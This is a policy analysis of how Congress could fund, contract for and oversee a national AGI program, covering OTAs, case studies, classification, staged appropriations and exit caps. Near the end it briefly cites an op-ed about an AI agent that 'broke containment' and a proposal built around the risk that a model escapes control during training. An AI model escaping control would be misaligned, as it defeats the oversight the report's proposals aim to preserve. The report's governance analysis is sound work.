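Despite the switch, Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the program's vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on the program. The estimated cost of developing and buying the whole system had risen from about $91 billion in 2003 to about $161 billion in 2006, as the Army added equipment, extended the schedule and learned how difficult the design was. Many of the technologies were immature when development began.

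The OTA made the costs harder to check, but it was not the main reason they grew. Under both agreements, the government reimbursed Boeing's costs and so carried the risk of overruns. An AGI program could repeat the mistake under either kind of agreement by committing to a large system before anyone knew how to build it.

### The Army headset

The Army used fixed prices and a commercial product for its augmented-reality headset, and had different problems. Microsoft won a prototype OTA worth about $480 million in 2018. In March 2021 the Army used its follow-on authority to award Microsoft a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion.

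Soldiers who tested early versions of the headset reported headaches and nausea. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the whole $21.9 billion if it bought headsets that soldiers did not want to use. The Army avoided a loss that large because the $21.9 billion in the production agreement was a ceiling and the Army placed orders gradually. By April 2025 it had obligated $1.4 billion, about 6 percent of the ceiling.

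The OTA let the Army move quickly to production, before it had settled whether the headset suited soldiers. Certified cost data would have let the Army check whether Microsoft's price was reasonable, but not whether the headset worked. An AGI program could limit the same risk by starting with small orders and making each larger one depend on tests with the people who will use the system.

A Pentagon software project had similar problems. The agency in charge signed a prototype OTA in 2018 for a new system to handle background investigations and planned to have it fully running in 2019. The project fell behind, but the agency still awarded a production OTA in 2021. By April 2025, the agency had obligated $324 million, and GAO had found that the project lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate.

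### NASA's commercial cargo program

NASA had better results when it paid companies to develop spacecraft that could carry supplies to the International Space Station. In 2006 it signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler under the same 1958 law that gave OTAs their name. NASA paid a fixed amount for each milestone, such as a design review or a test flight, and the companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves.

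Rocketplane Kistler could not raise its share of the funding. NASA ended the agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used the remaining money to bring in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX finished its demonstration flights in 2012 and Orbital followed in 2013. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million in total, and the company put in more than $450 million from other sources.

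In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost to develop. The model predicted almost $4 billion under NASA's traditional methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $390 million on the Falcon 9 and the smaller rocket that came before it, so even the lower prediction was more than four times that amount.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement. The model used data from earlier government programs, and NASA never paid anyone to build the same rocket under a traditional contract. SpaceX also made most of the parts itself and could sell the rocket to other customers. The agreement helped by letting NASA share the cost without controlling the design or requiring government accounting, but NASA could have put fixed milestone payments into a FAR contract too.

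NASA did use FAR contracts for regular cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. In December 2008 it ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, at fixed prices, before either company had flown any cargo there. The orders gave investors a reason to fund the development.

An AGI program could copy that division, with an OTA for development and a fixed-price contract for the service that follows. But NASA knew what it wanted to buy and could easily tell whether the cargo had arrived. The Pentagon could define "a million hours of computing" or "a model that passes these tests" just as clearly, but it would struggle to write a fixed-price order for AGI, and a company would struggle to price one.

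## What Congress can see

An agency that can't define AGI well enough to order it at a fixed price will also find it hard to show Congress what it is buying. Members would depend largely on legally required reports, most of which reach them after the agency has signed the agreements.

### What arrives before signing and what arrives after

The table lists the main sources of information on a Pentagon program that uses OTAs.

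| Source | When Congress gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Budget justification | With the president's budget, due in early February, about eight months before the fiscal year | Planned spending and the reasons for it, by program |
| Notice of a prototype OTA above $500 million | At least 30 days before signing | Section 4022 does not specify |
| Notice of a follow-on production award above $100 million | At signing | The official's written findings |
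| Entry in the federal procurement database | After signing | The vendor, the amount and other basic facts |
| Yearly report on OTAs | After the fiscal year ends | How the Pentagon used OTAs and how much it spent |
| GAO examination of a company's records | From signing until three years after the last payment | Whatever GAO chooses to review, within limits |

Congress receives only the budget justification and the notice of a very large prototype before the Pentagon commits money. The justification comes early enough for Congress to change the appropriation, but it usually contains little about the terms of individual agreements. The 30-day notice covers a particular agreement, but the committees that receive it cannot veto the agreement. To stop or delay it, they would have to persuade officials to wait or get a law passed within a month.

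The $500 million threshold applies to each agreement separately. The Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies in 2025 were worth up to a combined $800 million, but each had a ceiling of $200 million, so section 4022 did not require advance notice to Congress. Ten agreements of $450 million each would commit up to $4.5 billion without requiring that notice. A bill for an AGI program could apply the threshold to the program's total instead.

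The notices go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The House Science Committee, which oversees much of the government's civilian AI research, does not receive them. Section 4022 does not cover the Energy Department, but that department's annual spending acts have required it to tell appropriators three business days before making an award of $1 million or more.

The yearly report has a weaker legal basis than it used to. In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on the participants, payments, purpose and status of its prototype OTAs, along with successes and problems. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the first report was due at the end of 2019 and the last at the end of 2023. A separate law of December 2021 requires a yearly report with no end date, but it covers only the use of the agreements and the money involved. The Pentagon also had to report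 each year on research OTAs and explain why it had not used an ordinary contract or grant, until Congress repealed that requirement in 2014.

The Pentagon still produces the yearly report, but slowly. In April 2025 it was still compiling the one for fiscal 2024, which had ended almost seven months earlier. If an AGI program signed an OTA in October 2027, at the start of fiscal 2028, the report covering it would, on the same schedule, still be unfinished 18 months later, in April 2029.

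Appropriators have asked for faster information. In the statement accompanying the fiscal 2019 defense spending bill, they told the Pentagon to list every active prototype OTA in quarterly reports, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Such directions accompany a single year's bill, so a five-year program would need a permanent reporting requirement in law. Members can also learn about agreements from inspectors general or from the press, as when The Intercept sued for the AI contracts.

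### When GAO can examine a company's records

Prototype OTAs above $5 million generally include a clause that gives GAO access to the company's records, but the U.S. Code makes exceptions that could matter for AI companies. The clause does not apply if the company signed no other agreement in the previous year that allowed a government audit. A startup could therefore receive $400 million for its first government project without giving GAO access to its books.

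A narrower exception covers companies whose only government agreements in the previous year were OTAs or cooperative agreements. For these companies, GAO can examine only the types of records that the earlier agreements let the government examine. Suppose an AI company signs a small OTA in 2028 that lets auditors see its invoices but not its payroll. If it signs a $2 billion OTA within a year and has had no other government agreements, GAO still can't examine the payroll.

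The head of the contracting office can also waive the clause in the public interest. Congress and GAO must receive the reasons before the Pentagon signs the agreement, so a waiver at least gives Congress early warning.

The right to examine records does not give Congress regular reports. GAO usually begins a review when a committee requests one or a law requires it, and its 2025 review of OTAs took 17 months. For an AGI program, Congress could order yearly reviews in advance and, for companies that receive more than a set amount, remove the exceptions to the right to examine records.

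### GAO's tests of the Pentagon's figures

In its yearly report for fiscal 2023, the Pentagon listed 48 awards as FAR production contracts that had followed successful prototype OTAs. GAO found that only seven of them were FAR production contracts. Most of the other 41 were prototype or production OTAs.

The procurement database identifies production OTAs, but it cannot reliably identify FAR contracts that resulted from prototype OTAs. So each year a Pentagon office asks every part of the department for this information, and the officials who sign OTAs enter it by hand. The office mistakenly left a field out of its fiscal 2023 request, but restored it for fiscal 2024 and gave officials more guidance. The Pentagon had discussed changing the database but did not consider this a priority.

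GAO did not report how many genuine production contracts the Pentagon had left off the list, so the true number could be higher than seven. Congress therefore can't use the list to judge whether prototypes lead to anything the military uses. For an AGI program, Congress would struggle to tell a company that had delivered a working system from one that had received more development money.

GAO also examined 2,431 database records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 that involved consortium managers. In 2,036 of them, or 84 percent, officials had correctly named the member doing the work. In the other 395, they had named the consortium manager instead. A single record can be worth a few thousand dollars or hundreds of millions, so the 395 incorrect records could account for much more or much less than 16 percent of the spending.

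The errors come partly from how officials number the agreements. Suppose the Pentagon signs a base agreement with the manager of an AI consortium in 2028. A year later, the Pentagon gives one member a $300 million project to train a model and another a $40 million project to build sensors. If officials number the projects as changes to the base agreement, the database copies the manager's name into both entries, and officials can't add the members' names. Congress would see $340 million going to the manager instead of to the members doing the work.

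If officials gave each project its own award number, they could enter the name of the member doing the work. But separate numbers make it harder to add up what a whole consortium has received. Congress could solve both problems by requiring a separate number for every large project and the consortium's name on each entry. This would take little extra work, because officials already keep the members' names in their own files. GAO found that in one case they had added the missing names to the yearly report by hand.

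Research OTAs are even harder to find. The Pentagon reports them in a different database, together with grants and cooperative agreements, and does not mark which awards are OTAs. GAO could not work out the total in 2022. If an AGI program used research OTAs, Congress would need a separate list to know how much the program had spent on them.

### Repairs since 2018

Congress and GAO have been trying for years to improve the data on OTAs. In February 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) warned that the Pentagon lacked authoritative data for measuring and evaluating its use of OTAs. The Pentagon started entering production OTAs in the procurement database only that June.

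In July 2021 GAO recommended that agencies track which consortium members were doing the work. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to identify the organizations performing each project and to publish information on individual agreements in a searchable database. The secretary of defense can leave out agreements whose disclosure would raise national security concerns. In June 2022 the General Services Administration, which runs the procurement database, added fields for consortium members' names.

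GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, but the new fields did not solve the problem for projects recorded as changes to a base agreement. Three years later GAO found the 395 faulty records. The Pentagon's agreement with the recommendation and its action on it therefore did not show that the data had become reliable.

In September 2022 GAO reported that the Pentagon did not know how much money each consortium had received. GAO had to combine government data with figures from the managing organizations to find that the medical consortium had received $8 billion over three years, the armaments consortium $5 billion, and the aviation and missile consortium $2.6 billion. GAO recommended that officials report the figures by hand until the Pentagon had a proper tracking system, and the Pentagon agreed, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency, per GAO*.

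In December 2024, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a process for tracking awards to nontraditional companies and small businesses, including awards made through consortia. But the law does not require the Pentagon to track which prototypes lead to production, so even full compliance would not fix the list of 48 contracts.

GAO's 2025 review recommended that the Pentagon track FAR contracts that follow successful prototypes and that it report accurately on consortium members. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but in January 2026 GAO still listed them as open and had not reported whether the Pentagon had met the December 2025 deadline for the tracking process.

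The fiscal 2026 authorization act dropped broader proposals to overhaul reporting, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. The act also left the rules on notices and GAO access unchanged, according to a copy of the U.S. Code updated in September 2026.

### The covid vaccine agreements

By March 2021, the Defense, Health and Homeland Security departments had obligated at least $12.5 billion through OTAs to respond to covid, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). Of that, $8.9 billion went to seven agreements to develop and manufacture vaccines.

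The procurement database listed Advanced Technology International as the recipient of $7.2 billion of the Pentagon's covid money. The company manages consortia and does not make vaccines, and it passed nearly all the money on to five drugmakers, which received between $450 million and $2 billion each. A member of Congress who searched the database for those drugmakers would have missed some of the largest purchases of the pandemic.

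The departments had also failed to mark at least $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion as spending on covid. The National Institutes of Health had entered no covid OTAs in the database by mid-March 2021, but its officials told GAO in May that the agency had obligated about $520 million through such agreements. GAO left the $520 million out of the $12.5 billion because it had not checked the figure.

These were failures of record-keeping more than secrecy. The government announced its main vaccine deals, including a $1.95 billion order from Pfizer in July 2020, and everyone could see whether vaccines arrived. An AGI program's agreements might be confidential and its results hard to judge, in which case the database would matter more to Congress than it did in the pandemic.

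Congress waived the 30-day advance notice for covid OTAs and required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees only "as soon as is practicable" after starting one, according to the U.S. Code. The waiver suited an emergency in which a month's delay could lead to deaths. An AGI program planned over several years would have a weaker case for a waiver, since officials could send the notice while they were still negotiating.

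GAO also recommended that agencies consider a consistent way to track OTAs used in national emergencies. The board that oversees the database discussed the idea in February 2022, and none of its members saw a need for it. GAO closed the recommendation because it had asked agencies only to consider the change. Spending on an AGI program could also be hard to track, because it might be spread across agreements for chips, software and research. The bill could require every agency to put a common program code on each award.

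Another concern was the influence of the consortium managers, which can help agencies with work closely connected to awarding agreements. Federal policy calls for closer supervision of companies in that position. The Pentagon added some advice on this to its guide in 2023, but GAO considered it incomplete. In September 2025 the Pentagon said it would add the rest in a new version in 2026.

### How Congress paid for the Manhattan Project

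The vaccine program was public but badly recorded. The Manhattan Project was deliberately kept secret, and most of its money came from broad Army accounts labeled as funding for engineers and for speeding up war production.

Officials also kept investigators away. In June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, to stop looking into a huge plant in Washington State. Truman agreed. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, but Truman did not learn the details until he became president in April 1945.

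In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the project, and in June he briefed four senators. The leaders agreed to help get the money through without explaining it to other members. The Army had begun building its main plants about a year before the February meeting, so even the leaders could not have stopped the project without wasting a large investment. In May 1945, after the Army had spent most of the money, five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants in Tennessee.

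The arrangement looks better than it might have because the bomb worked. Had the project failed, Congress would have learned of one of the largest technical failures of the war only after paying for it. The secrecy also worked better against members of Congress than against the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained detailed designs.

The Army could hide the $2 billion it spent on the Manhattan Project because the war cost roughly $300 billion. An AGI program costing $2 billion a year would be an even smaller share of today's defense budget of about $1 trillion. But the Pentagon could not legally hide the program the same way, because Congress has since passed laws on how the Pentagon must report secret programs.

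### What changes when a program is classified

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work through special access programs, which limit information to approved people even among those with the right security clearance. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2019) requires the Pentagon to give the defense committees a description of each program, its major milestones, its past costs and its expected future costs by March 1 each year.

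The Pentagon must also notify those committees 30 days before it starts a special access program, whatever the cost. The committees would therefore get advance notice of a secret $300 million AI program, but not of an unclassified $300 million OTA. Other members of Congress and the public would know much less about the secret program.

The secretary of defense can withhold information from the yearly report if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the withheld information to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Even counting the leaders of the defense appropriations subcommittees, only about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress would receive it, and they would have to judge the program without help from most of their colleagues.

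For other classified work, committees put the details in classified annexes to their reports on the spending and authorization bills. An annex can set the amount for each secret program and give the agency instructions. Members outside the committee can usually ask to read it in a secure room, but they can't discuss it in public, and few of their staff have the clearances to help them.

The agency in charge also affects which committees are informed. If an intelligence agency ran the AGI program, the intelligence committees and the defense appropriators would be its main overseers, and the public would see only a total for all national intelligence spending. If the Energy Department ran it as open science, the science and energy committees would have a much larger role. A bill that let the president move the program between agencies could therefore change who oversees it, unless the bill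 named the committees that must receive every report.

Classification also limits the other sources in the table. The procurement database leaves out classified awards, and the 2021 law lets the Pentagon keep sensitive agreements out of its public database. GAO can review classified programs, but it may have to give its findings to a few committees instead of publishing them. Outside experts would not see a classified test, so they could not point out that it was too easy.

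### Secrecy and the yearly vote

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical details. If an AGI program found a cheaper way to train models, a public report could give that method to China. Details of the program's computer security could help someone steal the model. A rival might even be able to work out the size of a planned training run from a breakdown of spending on chips.

Hiding the total cost is harder to justify. Large data centers are visible from space, need permits and power lines, and use chips from companies that report their sales. AI companies also announce how much money they have raised. A rival could probably estimate the program's size from this evidence, while hiding the total would deprive members of Congress of the figure they need to compare the program with other uses of the money.

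Secrecy can also protect a failing program. The Navy developed its A-12 attack aircraft as a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the work was going well, but about a month later the contractors disclosed that they could not meet the schedule or the price. Some Navy officials had seen signs of trouble, but the warnings had not reached Cheney. He canceled the aircraft in January 1991. Managers had discouraged bad news, and secrecy had also reduced the number of people who could question the figures.

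A bill could sort information about the program by how much harm its release would do. The agency could publish the total obligated each quarter, the companies paid and whether the program had met its schedule. The defense committees could also see the test results, the terms of large agreements and the forecasts of future cost. Only a smaller group, including GAO staff with the right clearances, could see technical methods. The agency would have to prepare several versions of each report, and it might still hide embarrassing facts in a classified version. To limit that, the bill could let GAO recommend publishing information that the agency had classified without good reason.

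Better reports would be of limited use if Congress appropriated $10 billion at once and the agency obligated all of it before the first yearly report arrived. Even if some of the money were still unobligated, members who disliked the report would need a new law to take it back, which the president could veto. With annual appropriations, they could refuse to fund the program for the next year.

Secrecy makes this worse, because only the few members who know about the problem can start building a majority to stop the program, and they can't openly explain why. Congress can keep some control by releasing the money in stages, under a condition that appropriators call a fence. For example, it could let the agency obligate $2 billion at first and withhold the other $8 billion until the committees had received specific test results and GAO's assessment of them.

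If the condition required only that the agency submit a report, the agency could report bad results and still receive the money. A stronger condition would require a new vote in Congress, but that would bring back the uncertainty that companies want long-term funding to remove.

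## A worked example of a funding package

A hypothetical program shows what it costs companies to depend on later votes in Congress, and how much control Congress gives up by removing that dependence. Suppose Congress funds an AGI program at $20 billion a year from fiscal 2028 through 2032, for a total of $100 billion. Each year, $13 billion pays for computing and power, $5 billion for model development, and $2 billion for security and testing.

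### What $20 billion a year would buy

The sum is small beside the national projects that people compare with AGI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4 percent of the US economy, or about $122 billion in 2025, and the Apollo program's at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. If the economy has since grown about 5 percent in dollar terms, the 2026 figures are $128 billion and $256 billion.

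Berg and Ho estimated that, with money on Apollo's scale, a project that pooled the country's AI chips could finish a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI, the research institute that published their estimate, puts typical construction costs at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, so a site that size would cost about $222 billion. Berg and Ho assumed ample investment and political support, which the drafters of a funding bill can't take for granted.

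In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) thought a national project would cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, because they expected large cloud companies to spend that much on infrastructure in 2025. The four largest spent $413 billion that year (Quartz, 2026), and projections for 2026 range from $600 billion to $700 billion. By the same reasoning, a project that began now would cost more than $600 billion a year.

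A $20 billion program would have to be far more modest. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, with a range of $7 billion to $13 billion depending on how long the chips last. The program's $13 billion would cover about 1.5 gigawatts, before any profit for the site's owner. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It has committed to $70.7 billion in purchases and leases for the 12 months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

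So the program could run a secure government site and pay for serious research there, but it could not beat the companies by outspending them. It would still be much larger than the Genesis Mission. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, the chair of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission Subcommittee asked for at least $3 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028. The closest comparison is a May 2024 proposal by four senators to spend at least $32 billion a year on nondefense AI research, reported by AIP, a physics organization that covers science policy.

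### Three packages

In the first package, Congress appropriates $20 billion every year. The Pentagon signs one-year FAR contracts with four one-year options and decides each October whether to use the next one.

In the second, Congress also votes every year, but the Pentagon signs a five-year contract for the computing. It develops models through prototype OTAs, in which each year's stage depends on new money, and keeps security and testing on yearly contracts.

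In the third, Congress votes all $100 billion in the fiscal 2028 act, with no deadline, and the Pentagon spends it through OTAs. The Pentagon obligates the money for all five years of computing at the start, because the supplier insists on it, and the rest a year at a time.

Two of these packages need changes in the law as well as money. For the second, Congress would have to add computing to the services that the Pentagon can buy under multiyear contracts. For the third, it would have to allow OTAs for ordinary computing.

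The calculations assume the following:

- The Pentagon runs the program, and each year's money arrives on October 1. This is generous, given how often spending bills are late.
- Companies deliver $20 billion of work a year, and the Pentagon pays as they deliver.
- Congress decides in the summer of 2029 to stop the program, and work ends on September 30, the last day of the second year.
- The computing comes from one new 1.5-gigawatt site, ready on the first day. Epoch AI estimates $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other costs per gigawatt of server power, so the owner spends $45 billion on hardware and $21 billion on everything else.
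- The owner recovers the cost of the hardware over five years and of the rest over 20. It therefore charges $50.25 billion of its investment to a five-year contract.
- If the program stops, the owner can get back two-thirds of its remaining hardware cost by renting or selling the machines, but nothing for the buildings.
- A five-year contract costs 5 percent less than yearly ones for the same computing.
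- The supplier in the third package refuses to let the government leave early without paying the full price.
- Interest, inflation and changes in chip prices are zero.

### Stopping after two years

| | Yearly contracts with options | Multiyear contract and OTAs | All at once through OTAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated by September 30, 2029 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $79 billion |
| Paid for work already done | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
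| Still owed after stopping | Nothing | $12 billion | $39 billion |
| Total cost | $40 billion | $52 billion | $79 billion |
| Left unspent from $100 billion | $60 billion | $48 billion | $21 billion |
| Later funding votes the program needs | Three | Three | None |

The $12 billion in the second package is a cancellation fee. After two years, the owner still has $30.15 billion of its investment to recover, including $27 billion for hardware. It recovers $18 billion by finding other customers for the machines and claims the remaining $12.15 billion from the government.

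That figure depends heavily on the resale assumption. If the owner could reuse all the hardware at full value, the fee would fall to about $3 billion. If the contract let the owner claim for everything, the fee would rise to about $30 billion, and canceling would save only $9 billion of the $39 billion still to be paid for computing. An AI data center costs so much before it opens that, under a badly written ceiling, canceling can cost almost as much as continuing the contract.

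The five-year contract would save $3.4 billion if it ran to the end. With the $12 billion cancellation fee, it is worth signing only if the chance of stopping after two years is below 24 percent. That chance must be below 66 percent with the smaller fee and below 11 percent with the larger one.

The $39 billion in the third package would pay for three more years of computing that nobody would use. Some commercial contracts have similar terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver. If the Pentagon negotiated the second package's exit terms into its OTA, the total would drop from $79 billion to $52 billion, and the Pentagon could spend the freed $27 billion on something else unless Congress rescinded it.

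The first package looks best on these figures because the suppliers carry the risk. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is bound by its computing contracts while its own customers can leave at any time. Under this package, the government could also leave at any time. A company would probably not build a guarded site to government specifications on those terms, so the program might get no site at all, a risk the table leaves out.

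Suppose Congress wants to move $4 billion a year from computing to testing for the program's last three years. In the first package, the Pentagon buys less computing and owes nothing extra. In the second, cutting the computing by 31 percent could bring a fee of about $3.7 billion if the fee is proportional to the cut, nearly as much as the first year's extra testing. In the third, the Pentagon can move the money without a vote, but it has to take the $12 billion from the $21 billion it has not yet obligated, which would leave model development with $3 billion for three years instead of $15 billion.

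Either chamber can end the first two packages by refusing the fiscal 2030 money, and the president can't restore it with a veto. But a continuing resolution would normally keep the program going, so opponents would have to write an exclusion into it. Stopping the third package takes a new law. If the president vetoed it, opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

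The packages would also give members different information in the summer of 2029. In both yearly packages, members would have that year's budget request, which has to justify the next $20 billion. In the second package, they would also have the findings and cost analysis that the Pentagon sent before signing the multiyear contract, a list of the cancellation ceilings, and notices of the largest OTAs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must also tell the defense committees 10 days before it ends a multiyear contract. In the third package, the program would have no new money to request. Members would have the original notices and perhaps the yearly OTA report for fiscal 2028. None of the packages guarantees certified cost data, because most leading AI companies are exempt from providing it even under FAR contracts.

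### Proposals for controlling a national project

The Commission did not try to settle any of this. Kuiken, one of its members, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch."

Harris and Harris favor something close to the third package. They want no-year money because a superintelligence project "can't afford to have its funding frozen" by continuing resolutions, though they concede that Congress gives up some power by providing it. But they would use federal money differently. Investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

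This suggests a compromise for the $20 billion program. Congress could provide the $2 billion a year for security and testing as no-year money and vote on the other $18 billion annually. A late spending bill would then delay new research without sending the guards and testers home. Appropriators already set different spending deadlines within one account. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 would give the Army National Guard $11.5 billion for personnel and keep $6.3 million of it, for partnerships with other countries, available a year longer than the rest.

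*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, refining it, using it inside the project or giving it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project will sometimes have to pause because nobody can yet make such a case for very advanced models.

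Unless the contracts allow for a pause, three months without training would waste $3.25 billion of computing at the program's rate of $13 billion a year, and officials who had to explain that loss would be under pressure to keep going. A drafter who wants the board to be independent should therefore set the price of a pause in every computing agreement. The FAR's standard stop-work clause, which lets the government halt work for 90 days and then adjust the price, is a useful model.

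*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress make the decision later. Congress would give agencies a generous budget to develop and test prototypes, but an agency would need a new law before it used a system for sensitive work such as criminal investigations or domestic intelligence. Each approval could have an end date and become void if the agency broke its conditions. Officials who deployed a system without approval would face penalties like those in the Antideficiency Act.

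O'Keefe and Hastings-Woodhouse disagree in effect about where the danger begins. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with how a government would use a working system, so he can leave development unrestricted. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a model could escape control or be stolen during training, so a vote on deployment could come too late. Both concerns are reasonable for an AGI program, and funding is the one control that Congress can apply during either development or deployment.

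The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* would loosen controls by extending OTAs to the whole government and creating "colorless" AI money, which agencies could use for research or purchases. It argues that slow procurement delays or ends AI projects. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* predicts that a government AI project will begin in a crisis, when officials will use whatever plan exists. It recommends writing a plan now, with end dates, outside audits and guarantees that no single company controls the whole system.

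### Releasing the money in stages

The third package's main weakness is that Congress never has to vote again. A bill could keep the single appropriation and repair this with the following condition:

> The Secretary may obligate no more than $40 billion until Congress enacts a joint resolution releasing the rest. Beginning April 1, 2029, the President may request the release, and shall attach the program's test results and the Government Accountability Office's assessment of them. Each chamber shall vote within 30 days of the request.

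The bank rescue of 2008 is a partial model. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act let the Treasury use $250 billion at once and another $100 billion after the president certified a need. The last $350 billion became available after the president sent Congress a plan, unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 15 days. The Senate voted 52 to 42 in January 2009 not to block the money. The president could also have vetoed such a resolution. The draft above reverses the default, so the program stops unless majorities in both chambers vote to continue it.

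The bill can't save time by letting a committee release the money. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can bind the executive branch only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president.

Suppliers would dislike this condition more than any other, because it cuts certain funding from five years back to two. The Pentagon could not obligate all of the $65 billion for computing at the start. A late vote would also leave expensive machines idle, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time to bring a data center online matters more to its returns than energy costs or tax incentives. Opening the voting period six months before the money runs out would reduce the risk. Releasing the money after only a report would be faster still, but it would be a much weaker control.

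The objection that rivals will not wait is also strongest here. If China were a few months from AGI, a failed vote in Congress could do great harm. The bill could let the president release $5 billion once, enough for three months, after certifying that a rival was close to AGI. Without limits on the amount and number of uses, the president could rely on this exception instead of votes in Congress. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would create a Pentagon group to write classified assessments of rivals' military AI at least once a year, and the bill could require the certification to cite one of these assessments.

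A security test is easier to defend against this objection. Harris and Harris, who want to slow China's progress by almost any means, argue that until the labs can stop theft, faster American research helps China at least as much as the United States. If they are right, spending another $60 billion on a program that can't stop theft would help China.

### Capping the cost of leaving

The second package needs a limit on its cancellation fee, and the third needs a right to leave at all:

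> The government may end any agreement under this act at any time. Its total liability for doing so may not exceed $10 billion.

The statute for the National Sea-Based Deterrence Fund, which pays for the Navy's new ballistic missile submarines, sets a stricter limit for certain contracts. If the government terminates one, it owes no more than the money already obligated. OTAs already work much the same way.

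On the example's assumptions, the site's owner would lose $16.2 billion if the program stopped after one year and $12.15 billion if it stopped after two. With the cap, the owner would bear $6.2 billion or $2.15 billion of that loss. If the owner put the chance of each early stop at one in ten, it would need about $835 million more to cover the risk, or 1.3 percent of the five-year price. A more nervous supplier would charge more or refuse. The cap would be most valuable compared with a contract that let the owner claim $30 billion, because the owner would have to plan for other uses of its machines before it signed.

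With both conditions in force, stopping after two years would bring the total to $50 billion in the second package and to $40 billion, instead of $79 billion, in the third. But in the third package the Pentagon would have to hold back $10 billion of the $40 billion for the fee, so it could buy only $30 billion of work in the first two years. Someone who wants the program to move fast could fairly object that holding back this money cuts early research by a quarter. Congress could release $50 billion at first to restore that research, but this would put another $10 billion at risk.

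### Costs, names and competition

Two conditions would repair the gaps in information, which all three packages share:

> A company that receives more than $100 million under this act shall certify its cost data before agreeing to a fixed price, even if another law exempts it. This requirement does not apply to computing sold at prices that commercial customers pay. Within 30 days of an award, the Secretary shall publish the name of every company that receives more than $10 million from the award, including companies paid through a consortium or another contractor.

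The first is modeled on section 3702 of title 10, the ordinary law on certified cost data. A company that has never tracked its costs this way could need months to prepare, and one with plenty of private customers might decide it isn't worth the effort. Since the model developers would receive $25 billion over five years, a 1 percent price reduction would save $250 million. Rivals would gain little from the delay if companies prepared their figures while officials were still negotiating.

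The second is modeled on the Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006, which makes many contractors report their subcontracts for a public website. Publishing names takes almost no time. The serious objection is that foreign spies can use a list of suppliers to decide where to look, so the bill could let the Pentagon give the most sensitive names only to the defense committees.

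Competition needs its own condition, since both packages that use OTAs would let the Pentagon give production to the prototype's maker:

> The Secretary may not award production worth more than $1 billion without a new competition open to companies that did not build the prototype.

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 requires the Pentagon to plan for competition throughout a major program, but it lets officials choose methods other than a new contest. Requiring a new contest would make the prototype contract less attractive, because the maker could do the hard work and then lose the large order, so bidders might ask for more money at the start. The contest could also leave a working system unused for a year, which would be a disadvantage if a rival had one too. To avoid that delay, the bill could let the Pentagon buy up to a tenth of the planned quantity from the prototype's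 maker during the contest.

These conditions should apply to more than contracts and OTAs. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* points out that federal support for data centers can also include loans, loan guarantees, tax incentives and promises to buy output. If the bill covered only contracts and OTAs, the administration could support the same company through a loan without these conditions.

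### When the authority and the program end

An end date for the new contracting powers would make Congress reconsider them even if it never reconsidered the money:

> The authority to sign agreements under this act ends on September 30, 2030. Agreements signed by that date may continue until September 30, 2032.

The Energy Department's OTA authority expires on the same day in 2030, so an expiry date has precedent. Officials may rush to sign weak agreements just before the deadline, and companies may hesitate to prepare bids for work that Congress might not renew. Rivals would benefit if the powers lapsed by accident during an unrelated dispute. Congress could reduce that risk by renewing the powers a year early in the annual defense authorization act.

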